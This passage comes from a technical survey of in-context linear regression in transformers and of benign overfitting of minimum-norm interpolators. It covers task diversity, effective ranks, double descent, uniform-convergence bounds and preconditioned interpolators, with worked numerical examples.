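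Sign vectors raise the same difficulty. With Gaussian inputs and no noise, each of the 2²⁰ possible vectors almost surely gives a different label, so one example is in principle enough to identify the true one. The transformer's implied weights began to look like signs only after about ten examples. In smaller versions of the sign and low-rank problems, Panwar and colleagues estimated the posterior mean with a Monte Carlo sampler and found that the transformer's error was close to that of the estimate. For signs, this is evidence of optimality only if the sampler finds the one vector that fits.

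### When training contains few distinct tasks

The results above come from transformers trained with a new weight vector in every prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed pool of M weight vectors and chose the vector for each training prompt from that pool. They used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25.

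The predictor that minimises the training loss is then neither the minimum-norm interpolator nor ridge regression. It is a weighted average of the M vectors in the pool, where vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − xⱼᵀw⁽ⁱ⁾)² / 2σ²).

The three-candidate example in the first section was a noise-free case of this formula and gave (5/3, 5/3), not the minimum-norm (1, 2). This discrete predictor beats ridge regression on tasks from the pool, but on new Gaussian tasks ridge regression is optimal, and the discrete predictor does badly when M is small.

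With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks was close to the discrete predictor's, and the transformer did poorly on new tasks. With larger pools, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the discrete predictor's did. Training on more prompts per task made the transformer more like the discrete predictor below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks nearly optimally, but training did not find an existing predictor with a lower training loss.

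Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations, blurred memory of the pool and unfinished training. For the first, they replaced each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width, but the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred version. For the second, they trained a smaller network four times as long, and the threshold did not move. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at d = 8 to 2¹⁶ at d = 32.

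A better explanation is the order in which a network learns the two solutions. In a similar experiment with between 2⁷ and 2¹¹ tasks, Panwar and colleagues found that the transformer first matched ridge regression on new tasks and then lost this ability as training continued. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically, with test loss rising during training when there are few tasks and falling throughout when there are many. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are. That paper also proposes a second threshold, beyond which the network probably lacks the capacity to store and retrieve all the tasks.

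The shift from memorising to generalising also appears in other problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for predicting draws from urns as well as for regression. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), training on more distinct tasks improved two types of learner on unseen tasks, but the one with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks.

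The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew a new ten-dimensional weight vector for each prompt from a cap of the unit sphere around one fixed direction. When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the transformer did well only on tasks inside it. With short prompts it beat least squares on those tasks, because it could use the restriction on the weights. With wider caps it did well over the whole sphere, and its errors resembled those of least squares.

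A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the cap could not do this. Goddard and colleagues assume that such a learner would choose the nearest vector on the cap. This overstates its error, since a posterior mean can lie inside the sphere, but their conclusion still holds. For a 120° cap, every average of vectors in the cap is at least 0.5 away from the opposite pole, so the learner's squared error there is at least 0.25 on inputs of unit variance, a quarter of the null predictor's. The transformer generalised better because it departed from the optimal solution of its training problem.

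### Larger weights and unfamiliar inputs

The minimum-norm formula works the same way at any scale. If the true weights triple, the labels and predictions also triple, and an exact solution remains exact. A network that computed the formula in general would share this property.

The transformer of Garg and colleagues was only partly robust to changes in the scale of the weights and inputs. With 40 examples, tripling the weights raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. When inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, it matched least squares up to ten examples, but then its error stopped falling. Larger networks were generally more robust to such changes.

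In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found a sharper failure in polynomial regression with one input variable. They trained 12-layer networks on noise-free polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range at test time. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on the original range, 0.04 when the range doubled, 0.62 when it tripled and 27 when it was ten times as wide. The last figure is about 60% of the null predictor's error. Least squares stayed exact at every range because the prompt still determined the line.

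Part of the cause is a normalisation step just before the output, which limits the size of any prediction. But a network trained without this step also failed, as did one whose labels Naim and colleagues rescaled within each prompt. They also found that on unfamiliar problems, the network's attention can concentrate on a few of the examples. A close match to the target curve is therefore poor evidence that the network contains a general least-squares procedure, although it is strong evidence of how the network behaves on prompts like those in training.

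### What the network computes inside

Even if a transformer's predictions matched those of the minimum-norm interpolator on every prompt, the match would not show which algorithm the transformer uses. The pseudoinverse formula and gradient descent run to convergence from zero both produce this interpolator, so distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the network.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement either kind of method. Their construction for a step of gradient descent needs a hidden size proportional to d, and the one for updating a ridge solution needs a hidden size proportional to d². Trained networks with hidden sizes of only 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16 behaved much like ridge regression, so they probably use a method that needs a smaller hidden size than the second construction. On noise-free problems, the behaviour also depended on depth. One-layer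 networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched the minimum-norm solution.

They also trained small models, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the network's activations. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, as one would expect if the network computed the weights from Xᵀy. However, a probe can find information that the network never uses. It can also do some of the computation itself, especially if it is nonlinear, as the successful probes were here.

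More recent work links the algorithm to particular architectures. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, builds a small transformer that computes the closed-form least-squares solution with the help of layer normalisation and without gradient steps. In one experiment, a trained network used this construction, but it was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with an ℓ₁ penalty that favoured sparse parameters.

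Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask when several layers have an advantage over one layer that can pass on the same total amount of information. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones to choose what to extract next. This does not help with a Gaussian prior because the labels do not affect how much uncertainty remains, which is also why adaptive measurements did not help in the previous section. With a prior in which the weights follow a branching tree, several layers do better because each layer can narrow the search to one branch. Raj and Reddy also altered internal signals in trained networks and confirmed that the intermediate results steer the later layers, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides.

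This result is consistent with the poor performance of one-layer networks in the earlier experiments, because the number of examples differs. Raj and Reddy let the number of examples go to infinity, so the average of y·x over the prompt equals the true weights plus some noise, and a single layer can compute an average. The earlier experiments used about as many examples as dimensions, so the inputs overlap and the solution requires inverting a matrix.

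In a related experiment, the hidden vector changes from one example to the next. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, found that large transformers with long prompts then approximate the Kalman filter, the optimal method for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Smaller transformers with short prompts behave more like ordinary regression, which ignores the changes.

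### Exact learning curves for next-token prediction

An and Huang's theory, which supplied noise-free errors in the previous section, gives complete curves for a simpler case. Their linear self-attention layer learns its D weights from αD training sequences of N tokens each, not from a prompt. The product αN corresponds to n/d, so the noise-free Bayes error follows the same straight line.

With noisy labels, the curves separate. If the penalty matches the noise and the prior, the error of the posterior mean falls smoothly as data accumulate, approaching Δ/(α(N + 1)), where Δ is the suitably scaled noise variance. A posterior sample again has exactly twice the error. If the penalty goes to zero, the posterior mean becomes the minimum-norm interpolator for αN < 1, and its error is

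1 − αN + Δα(N − ½)/(1 − αN).

The first part comes from the weights that the data leave undetermined, and the second from fitting the noise. For sequences of five tokens and Δ = 0.1, the error is 0.59 at αN = 0.5 and 0.91 at αN = 0.9. At αN = 0.95 it reaches 1.76, above the null predictor's error of 1. It diverges at αN = 1, where the number of equations equals the number of weights, and falls again beyond αN = 1.

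Lowering the temperature to zero has the same effect on the posterior mean as removing the penalty, because the mean depends only on the ratio of the two. When αN > 1, posterior samples converge to the mean as the temperature goes to zero, so the factor of two disappears, but they stay spread out if the penalty is removed at a fixed temperature. Any fixed positive penalty, at a fixed temperature, removes the divergence at αN = 1.

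## Noisy labels and the conditions for a harmless exact fit

Suppose the labels are now y = Xw⋆ + ξ, where the noise ξ has independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². Ridge regression is then Bayes-optimal under a Gaussian prior, as in the previous section. The minimum-norm oracle must also fit the noise, so it can approach that optimum but never reach it. The difference is negligible in some problems, while in others the exact fit is worse than always predicting zero.

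Inserting the noisy labels into the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator splits it into two parts:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw⋆ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

With noisy labels, the minimum-norm interpolator is the sum of two weight vectors. The first is the fit the learner would have found without noise, and the second is the smallest weight vector that reproduces the noise. Since the noise is independent of the inputs and averages to zero, the expected excess risk is the sum of a signal term and a noise term. The signal term, or squared bias, is the error of the noise-free fit. The noise term, or variance, comes from the second vector alone.

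### Uncorrelated features and the peak at γ = 1

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, computed both terms for independent features with mean zero and variance one. As n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n above 1, the excess risk approaches

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

where r² = ‖w⋆‖² is the strength of the signal.

The signal term is the noise-free error from before, and it grows with γ. The noise term shrinks as γ grows, because a larger model can spread the same noise over more weights. For example, the smallest weights that produce an output of 1 from m features all equal to 1 are 1/m each, and their squared length is 1/m. For Gaussian inputs and finite sizes, the expected noise term is exactly σ²n/(d − n − 1) (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025, *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*).

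The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so the null predictor's excess risk is 1 throughout. The sampled interpolator is drawn from the correct Gaussian prior, conditioned on fitting the noisy labels exactly, and the random draw adds a further r²(1 − 1/γ) to its error. The last column shows ridge regression with the best penalty, which is Bayes-optimal under that prior.

| γ | Signal term | Noise term | Minimum-norm interpolator | Sampled interpolator | Bayes-optimal ridge |
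|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 2.68 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.58 | 0.81 |

At γ = 1.1 the minimum-norm interpolator is far worse than the null predictor, almost entirely because of the noise. With nearly as many equations as weights, some training inputs are nearly linear combinations of the others, and fitting their independent noise requires very large weights. Suppose the true weights are zero, the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the noise values are 0 and 1. The only exact fit is (0, 10), which has an excess risk of 100.

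Below γ = 1 an exact fit is generally impossible, and ordinary least squares has an excess risk of σ²γ/(1 − γ). With σ² = 0.25, this is 0.25 at γ = 0.5 and 2.25 at γ = 0.9. So as the model grows, the error rises to a peak at γ = 1 and then falls, a shape called double descent. The next-token learning curves in the previous section diverge for the same reason.

Because of the peak, adding data while the number of weights stays fixed can raise the error of the exact fit. Going from n = d/2 to n = d/1.1 nearly doubles the training set and raises that error from 0.75 to 2.59. The same extra data lowers the error of ridge regression from 0.64 to 0.43. The ridge penalty can be chosen from the training data alone. Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each penalty on examples left out of the fit one at a time, leads to the same limiting error as the best penalty.

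The formula also implies that if r² ≤ σ², the exact fit never beats the null predictor for γ > 1. With r² = 4σ², as in the table, it does once γ exceeds 4/3, and its lowest error for γ > 1 is 0.75, at γ = 2. For larger γ the error rises back towards 1. The interpolator comes closer to ridge regression there, but only because neither can learn much.

In this model the second descent never reaches the low errors available when γ is close to zero. That can change if a larger model captures part of the signal that a smaller one misses. Hastie and colleagues give the learner only some of the relevant features, so the missing ones act as extra noise. Suppose r² = 5, σ² = 1 and the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + γ). Then every model with γ below 1 is worse than the null predictor, which always predicts zero and has an error of 5. The lowest error, about 4.62, comes from an exact fit near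 γ = 5.5, well beyond the peak, but it is less than 8% below the null predictor's error.

These limits hold for independent features with slightly more than four finite moments, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. Hastie and colleagues also prove them, under an isotropic prior, for the outputs of a random one-layer network whose activation function has no constant or linear component.

Choosing a different exact fit does not remove the noise term. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, show that for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, even the best possible interpolator has an expected excess risk of σ²n/(d − n − 1). Benign overfitting therefore requires d to grow faster than n. But when the inputs all have equal variance, this growth makes the minimum-norm interpolator lose almost all of the signal.

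### Effective ranks

Unequal variances can resolve this conflict. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which patterns of variance allow it. Rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, and order their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. For any cut-off k, define two effective ranks:

r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ².

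Both r_k and R_k measure how many directions remain after the first k, but they are smaller than the actual count when the remaining variances are unequal. If m directions remain with equal variances, both are m. For variances of 3, 1, 1 and 1, r₀ is 2 and R₀ is 3. R_k is never smaller than r_k.

The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. It separates a few strong directions from a weak tail that spreads over many more than n directions. If k* is small compared with n, the noise term is, up to constant factors,

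σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first part is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples, and the second is the error from storing the noise from n labels in the tail. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a better proof could improve only the constants. If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ², however much data the learner has.

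"Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression" calls a sequence of problems benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all go to zero. The third condition limits the error in estimating the signal by keeping the total variance small compared with n times the largest variance.

The conditions are in tension because the tail variances must shrink slowly enough to spread over many directions, yet their sum must stay small. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, very few patterns of variance satisfy both. If λₖ = 1/k², then r_k is only about k, so k* is about bn and the overfitting is tempered at best. Variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)) are benign only when α = 1 and β > 1.

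Overfitting is benign under much weaker conditions when the dimension is finite but grows with the data. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that fall exponentially and add a small equal variance ε to each of d directions. Overfitting is then benign if d grows faster than n and the total added variance εd grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n. A little noise in every feature is thus enough to make exact fitting safe where it would otherwise fail.

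### How weak directions absorb the noise

Take 10 strong directions with variance 1, 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001, and n = 1,000 examples. Beyond the tenth direction both effective ranks are 100,000, which is a hundred times n. For any smaller cut-off, r_k is at most 20. So k* = 10 for any b up to 100, and the noise term is about

σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ².

Least squares on the ten strong features alone would have a noise term of about 0.01σ². Including 100,000 nearly useless features and fitting all the noise exactly adds only another 0.01σ².

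To see why, write X_S for the strong columns of X and X_W for the weak ones. The interpolator depends on XXᵀ = X_SX_Sᵀ + X_WX_Wᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between training inputs. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with a typical inner product of only 0.03. The second matrix is therefore close to 10 times the identity, and the strong weights are close to

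X_Sᵀ(X_SX_Sᵀ + 10I)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression on the strong features with a penalty of 10, the sum of the weak variances. The penalty arises even though the learner fits the labels exactly without an explicit one. Since X_SᵀX_S is about 1,000 times the identity, the penalty multiplies the strong weights by about 1,000/1,010, shrinking them by about 1%.

The weak weights fit the residuals left by ridge regression, which here are mostly noise. Each training input has a direction among the weak features that it barely shares with the other inputs, so the interpolator can correct its prediction for that input with little effect on the rest. These corrections give the weak weights a combined length of about 10σ. On a training input, their contribution has a typical size of σ, which matches the noise. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the corrections, so they contribute only about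 0.1σ to its prediction. Squaring this gives the extra 0.01σ².

Zhou and colleagues built a model with a fixed number of useful features and a growing number of "junk" features. For each sample size n, the total variance of the junk features, λ, stays fixed as more are added. As the number of junk features goes to infinity, the expected error of the minimum-norm interpolator converges to that of ridge regression on the useful features with penalty λ. If λ grows more slowly than n, this error approaches the optimum as n increases.

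The example can fail with different numbers. With 2,000 weak directions of variance 0.005, the built-in penalty is still 10, but there are too few directions to spread the noise thinly, and even the best possible interpolator has an excess risk of about 0.99σ². With 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, there are enough directions to spread the noise, but the penalty rises to 1,000. The strong weights then shrink by half, which produces an error equal to a quarter of the signal variance in those directions.

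### What happens to the signal

Bartlett and colleagues bound the signal term less sharply than the noise term. Their bound on the signal term includes the product of ‖w⋆‖², an unspecified constant and √(r₀/n), which is 0.14 in the main example. The actual loss on the strong directions is far smaller, because a 1% error in the weights gives a squared error of 0.0001 times the weights' squared length.

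Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, close this gap. For a suitable cut-off k, and up to constants, their bound on the signal term is

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ(wᵢ⋆)² + (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ / n)² Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ (wᵢ⋆)²/λᵢ.

The first part is the whole signal in the weak directions, all of which the interpolator loses, as the null predictor would. The second part describes the shrinkage of the strong weights, and in the example it equals the 0.0001 just computed. Tsigler and Bartlett prove a matching lower bound on the average over random sign changes of the true weights, if the coordinates of the inputs are independent.

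Benign overfitting therefore requires the true signal to lie mostly in the strong directions. If the prior were equally wide in every direction, the weak directions in the example would hold half of the signal variance, since 100,000 × 0.0001 equals 10 × 1. No learner could recover much of that half from 1,000 examples. If the noise were also small, the minimum-norm interpolator would be close to Bayes-optimal, but its error would still be large.

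The upper bounds also cover ridge regression with an explicit penalty, which adds to the built-in one. If the built-in penalty is too strong, the best explicit penalty can be negative. In the example, an explicit penalty of −5 would halve the effective penalty. The error from shrinkage would fall to a quarter, while the error from noise stored in the weak directions would roughly quadruple. Tsigler and Bartlett find that this can reduce the total error when the signal is strong compared with the noise. A negative penalty helps only when the true coefficients are more concentrated in the strong directions than the equal-width prior assumes. Under that prior, the optimal penalty is positive.

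Hastie and colleagues give a more natural example of the same effect. The labels depend on a few hidden variables, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. As the number of features grows, the measurement noise averages out, and the error of the exact fit falls steadily beyond γ = 1. With 20 examples per hidden variable and many features, the best explicit penalty goes to zero even though the labels are noisy, because noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

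Tsigler and Bartlett also drop the earlier requirement that the inputs be a linear transformation of independent coordinates. That requirement had ruled out many kernel methods. Bartlett and colleagues point out that it also fails for the linear approximation of a very wide neural network, the case that had motivated much of this research.

### Why the usual generalisation bounds fail

Learning theorists often use uniform convergence to prove that a model generalises. They choose a class of predictors that contains the learned one and show that the training error and the expected error differ by at most some ε for every member of the class at once. An interpolator has zero training error, so its expected error would then be at most ε.

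Expected error here includes the noise in new labels, so even the true weights have an error of σ². A proof that overfitting is benign therefore requires ε to approach σ², and a bound of 2σ² is too loose. According to Zhou and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin argued in a 2019 talk that no uniform bounds were tight enough and that there was "no reason they should exist".

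The set of all weight vectors no longer than ŵ, the obvious class to use, is far too large in the junk-features model. The squared length of ŵ grows like σ²n/λ because ŵ has to fit the noise. The class therefore also contains vectors that put all of that length into useful directions and predict very badly. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between training and expected error in this class goes to infinity, even though the error of ŵ goes to σ².

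Restricting the bound to a smaller class doesn't make the argument work. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, considered only the classifiers that gradient descent produces. In their examples, these classifiers all have test errors below some small ε, but a two-sided uniform bound cannot guarantee an error below 1 − ε. Zhou and colleagues use a simple symmetry to adapt the idea to regression.

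Reversing the sign of every junk feature in a typical training set gives a set that is exactly as likely as the original. An interpolator trained on the reversed set has the same weights on the useful features and the opposite weights on the junk. Its error on new data is near σ², as it is for the original interpolator. On the original training set, however, its junk weights contribute −ξ where the labels contain +ξ, so each residual is about 2ξ and the average squared error is 4σ². The largest gap between these two errors is therefore at least 3σ² over any class that contains the algorithm's typical outputs.

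This predictor is good and has high error only on another training set, yet a two-sided bound on the gap must allow for it. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out a one-sided bound, but existing proofs essentially control both directions.

### Bounds that hold for low-norm interpolators

The remedy is to compare ŵ only with predictors that both fit the same training data and have a small norm, because neither condition is sufficient alone. In the junk-features model, Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest expected error among exact fits with norm at most α‖ŵ‖ approaches α²σ². An exact fit whose norm is 10% larger than that of ŵ therefore has an error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, and an excess risk of at most 0.21σ².

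The main example shows where this protection comes from. Suppose another exact fit, ŵ + v, changes one strong weight by 1. This changes the 1,000 training predictions by amounts whose squares sum to about 1,000. The weak weights in v must cancel these changes, which requires a squared length of about 1,000/10 = 100. Only very long vectors can therefore have serious errors in the strong weights. When noise dominates the length of ŵ, its squared length is about 100σ², and making it 10% longer adds another 21σ². Since each unit of squared error requires 100 units of squared length, this addition allows an excess risk of 0.21σ².

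An interpolator sampled from a prior can predict badly even when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well. Let the ten strong true weights equal 1 and the weak ones 0, so the null predictor has an excess risk of 10. A sampler that uses the prior N(0, I) adds a random vector v to the minimum-norm interpolator. The squared length of v is about 99,000, which raises the excess risk by about 10, so the sampler does no better than the null predictor. On the same data, the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of about 0.02σ² + 0.001. Overfitting is benign in this example for exact fits with small norm, but most exact fits under that prior have large norms.

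Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the guarantee to Gaussian inputs with general covariances. For a suitable split into strong and weak directions, every exact fit of length at most B has an expected error of at most about B²T/n, where T is the sum of the weak variances. Earlier bounds had the same form but carried a factor of up to 200,000 log³ n, which is useless when the answer must be exactly σ². Combined with an estimate of the length of ŵ, the new bound gives

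(σ + ‖w⋆‖√(T/n))².

In the example, this bound is (σ + 0.1‖w⋆‖)², which is looser than the one from analyzing ŵ directly. But the argument applies to every fit with nearly minimal norm, including those a training algorithm reaches when it misses the exact minimum. It also recovers a slightly more general version of Bartlett and colleagues' conditions, one that allows a few very large variances.

Bartlett and Long had proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound also uses the fact that the training error is zero. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this requirement. It bounds the expected error by roughly (√L + C)², where L is the training error and C measures how well the class can fit random labels. Setting L to zero recovers the result for exact fits,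 and the formula also covers ridge regression and nearly exact fits.

The proofs depend on Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir show that for norms other than the Euclidean, such as ℓ₁, benign overfitting can behave very differently with non-Gaussian data, although Koehler and colleagues saw no reason why the result should be limited to Gaussian inputs. For the Euclidean norm, *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) describes the necessary and sufficient conditions as known. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) obtains bounds for binary classification that are close to those of Tsigler and Bartlett.

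### Starting from another task's solution

Kim and colleagues ask whether data from a related task can improve an exact fit. They first find the minimum-norm interpolator of the related (source) data, then choose the exact fit to the target data nearest to those weights. Gradient descent on the target data would find the same solution if it started from the source weights. This solution matches the ordinary minimum-norm fit in the directions that the target data determine, and the source weights in all other directions.

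The price is a second dose of noise. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, let q be the number of source examples and δ² the squared distance between the true weights of the two tasks. The signal term becomes

(1 − n/d)[(1 − q/d)r² + (q/d)δ²],

and the noise term grows by (1 − n/d)σ²q/(d − q − 1), if the source labels are equally noisy.

With the values from the first table, γ = 2 and equal numbers of source and target examples, the target data alone give an excess risk of 0.75. If δ² = 0.1, adding the source data reduces it to 0.65. Transfer helps when δ² is below 0.5 and hurts when it is above. Kim and colleagues also find differences between the input distributions of the two tasks that reduce the added noise while keeping the benefit. They call these shifts a "free lunch" and propose a test that uses the data to choose useful sources.

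More source data can increase the excess risk, because the source fit has its own peak. If q rises from d/2 to d/1.1 in the same example, the signal term falls from 0.28 to 0.09, but the total excess risk rises to 1.59.

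## Correlated features, where other exact fits beat the smallest one

When features are correlated, a learner that fits its training data exactly can predict much better with a fit other than the smallest one. Rotating the coordinates turns correlated features into uncorrelated ones with unequal variances, without changing any Euclidean norm. For example, two features of variance 1 with correlation 0.6 become one feature of variance 1.6 and one of variance 0.4.

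Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The excess risk of w is (w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆), so an error in a weight adds more to the risk if its feature varies more, whereas the Euclidean norm counts all weights equally.

### The price that every exact fit pays

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli et al., 2019) derives the best possible interpolator with a change of variables. Let u = Σ^½(w − w⋆) be the rescaled error, so that the excess risk is ‖u‖². Let Z = XΣ^−½ be the whitened inputs, whose features are uncorrelated and have variance one. Since y = Xw⋆ + ξ, the weights w fit the labels exactly if and only if Zu = ξ.

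The best possible interpolator therefore has the smallest u that fits the noise alone:

u = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ξ, with excess risk ξᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

Its weights are w⋆ + Σ^−½u. It reproduces the signal perfectly, because it knows w⋆, and it pays only for the noise.

The training input is again (1, 2), with true weights (1, 1), noise 2 and label 5, but the two features now have variances 1 and 4. The whitened input is (1, 1), so u = (1, 1) and the best possible interpolator is (2, 1.5), with an excess risk of 2. The minimum-norm interpolator is still (1, 2), and its excess risk is now 4.

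Averaging over the noise turns the excess risk into σ² times the trace of (ZZᵀ)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs, the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussians whatever Σ is, and the expected trace is n/(d − n − 1). This gives the price of fitting the noise stated in the previous section:

σ²n/(d − n − 1).

With 1,000 examples, it is about σ² for 2,000 features and 0.1σ² for 11,000. For other inputs, Muthukumar and colleagues prove lower bounds that hold with high probability. These bounds are of order σ²n/d if the whitened inputs have light tails, and weaker by a factor of log n if they are merely bounded.

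### The best exact fit without knowing the truth

Oravkin and Rebeschini look for the best exact fit that can be computed without knowing the true weights or the noise. They consider response-linear rules, which multiply the label vector y by a matrix that may depend on the training inputs, the feature covariance Σ, the prior covariance Φ of the true weights and the noise variance. Ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator both have this form.

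When the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the solution follows from the posterior mean w₀. Given the data, the expected excess risk of any weights w is a constant plus (w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀). The best exact fit is thus the one nearest to w₀, with distance measured by Σ:

w₀ = ΦXᵀ(XΦXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

w_O = w₀ + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀).

The first line is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is ridge regression if the prior has the same variance in every direction. The second line removes its remaining training errors while changing predictions on new inputs as little as possible. Under Gaussian assumptions, no other exact fit computed from the same information does better, whether or not it is linear in the responses. Oravkin and Rebeschini prove that, under mild conditions, the formula is still the best response-linear exact fit for other priors and noise distributions with the same means and covariances.

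In the two-weight example, suppose the prior is N(0, I) and the noise variance is 1. The posterior mean is then the ridge solution found earlier, (0.83, 1.67). To fit the data exactly, the rule w_O adds the correction (0.42, 0.21), which is larger for the feature with the smaller variance, and gives (1.25, 1.875). This correction adds 0.35 to the expected excess risk, while the minimum-norm interpolator's correction, (0.17, 0.33), adds 0.47.

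The residuals y − Xw₀ are on average no larger than the noise, so correcting them adds at most the risk given in the previous subsection. For Gaussian inputs, the expected risk of w_O is therefore at most σ²n/(d − n − 1) above the Bayes optimum, while the minimum-norm interpolator has no such guarantee.

Preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by Σ⁻¹, reaches w_O if it starts at w₀ and converges. The weights move only in directions of the form Σ⁻¹Xᵀa, so on convergence they reach the exact fit nearest to the starting point, as measured by Σ. Training from w₀ begins at the Bayes-optimal predictor and moves away from it, so on average its predictions get worse as the fit improves.

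If all features have equal variance and the prior is equally wide in all directions, both w₀ and the correction are linear combinations of the training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit of this form, so w_O equals it at any noise level.

### Lowest bias and lowest variance

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, had earlier studied preconditioned gradient descent that starts at zero. With a preconditioner P, it reaches

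w_P = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y.

They minimised the bias and variance parts of the risk separately, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Setting P = Φ gives the lowest bias. Its solution is the Bayes-optimal fit to noise-free labels, which is the minimum-norm interpolator if the prior has the same variance in every direction. Setting P = Σ⁻¹ gives the lowest variance, σ²/(γ − 1), which equals the total risk of the best possible interpolator in the same limit. Preconditioners between the two trade bias against variance.

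With P = Σ⁻¹, the solution is the exact fit with the smallest wᵀΣw, the average squared prediction on new inputs, so its predictions are the closest to those of the null predictor. This is ideal for fitting noise, which should affect new predictions as little as possible, but it also suppresses the signal.

Oravkin and Rebeschini recover both solutions as limits of w_O. As the noise goes to zero, w₀ already fits the data and w_O has the lowest bias. As the signal goes to zero, w₀ also goes to zero and w_O has the lowest variance. They also prove that the second rule has the lowest variance of all exact fits for every n and d, not just in the limit. The part of an exact fit that comes from the noise must reproduce the noise, and the best possible interpolator does this with the least added error.

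### When the smallest fit is arbitrarily worse

To show how large the gap can be, Oravkin and Rebeschini take twice as many features as examples. Half of the features have variance 1, and the other half have a smaller variance ρ. The prior is equally wide in all directions, with an average squared length r². As n grows, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches

(r²/2)√ρ + (σ²/2)(√ρ + 1/√ρ).

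(Their formula for the second term is larger by σ², the noise in a new label.) The minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk goes to infinity as ρ goes to zero, while the lowest-variance rule's excess risk approaches r²/4 + σ².

Here the number of strong features equals the number of examples, n. The minimum-norm interpolator relies on the strong features because weak features need much larger weights to change a prediction by the same amount. It therefore comes close to solving n equations with n unknowns, the situation that produces the peak at γ = 1. The lowest-variance rule avoids the peak by using the weak features to fit much of the noise. If the number of strong features differs from n by a fixed proportion, the minimum-norm interpolator's variance does not diverge.

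The table gives limiting excess risks for r² = 1.

| Predictor | ρ = 1, σ² = 1 | ρ = 0.0001, σ² = 1 | ρ = 0.0001, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 1.50 | 50.0 | 0.51 |
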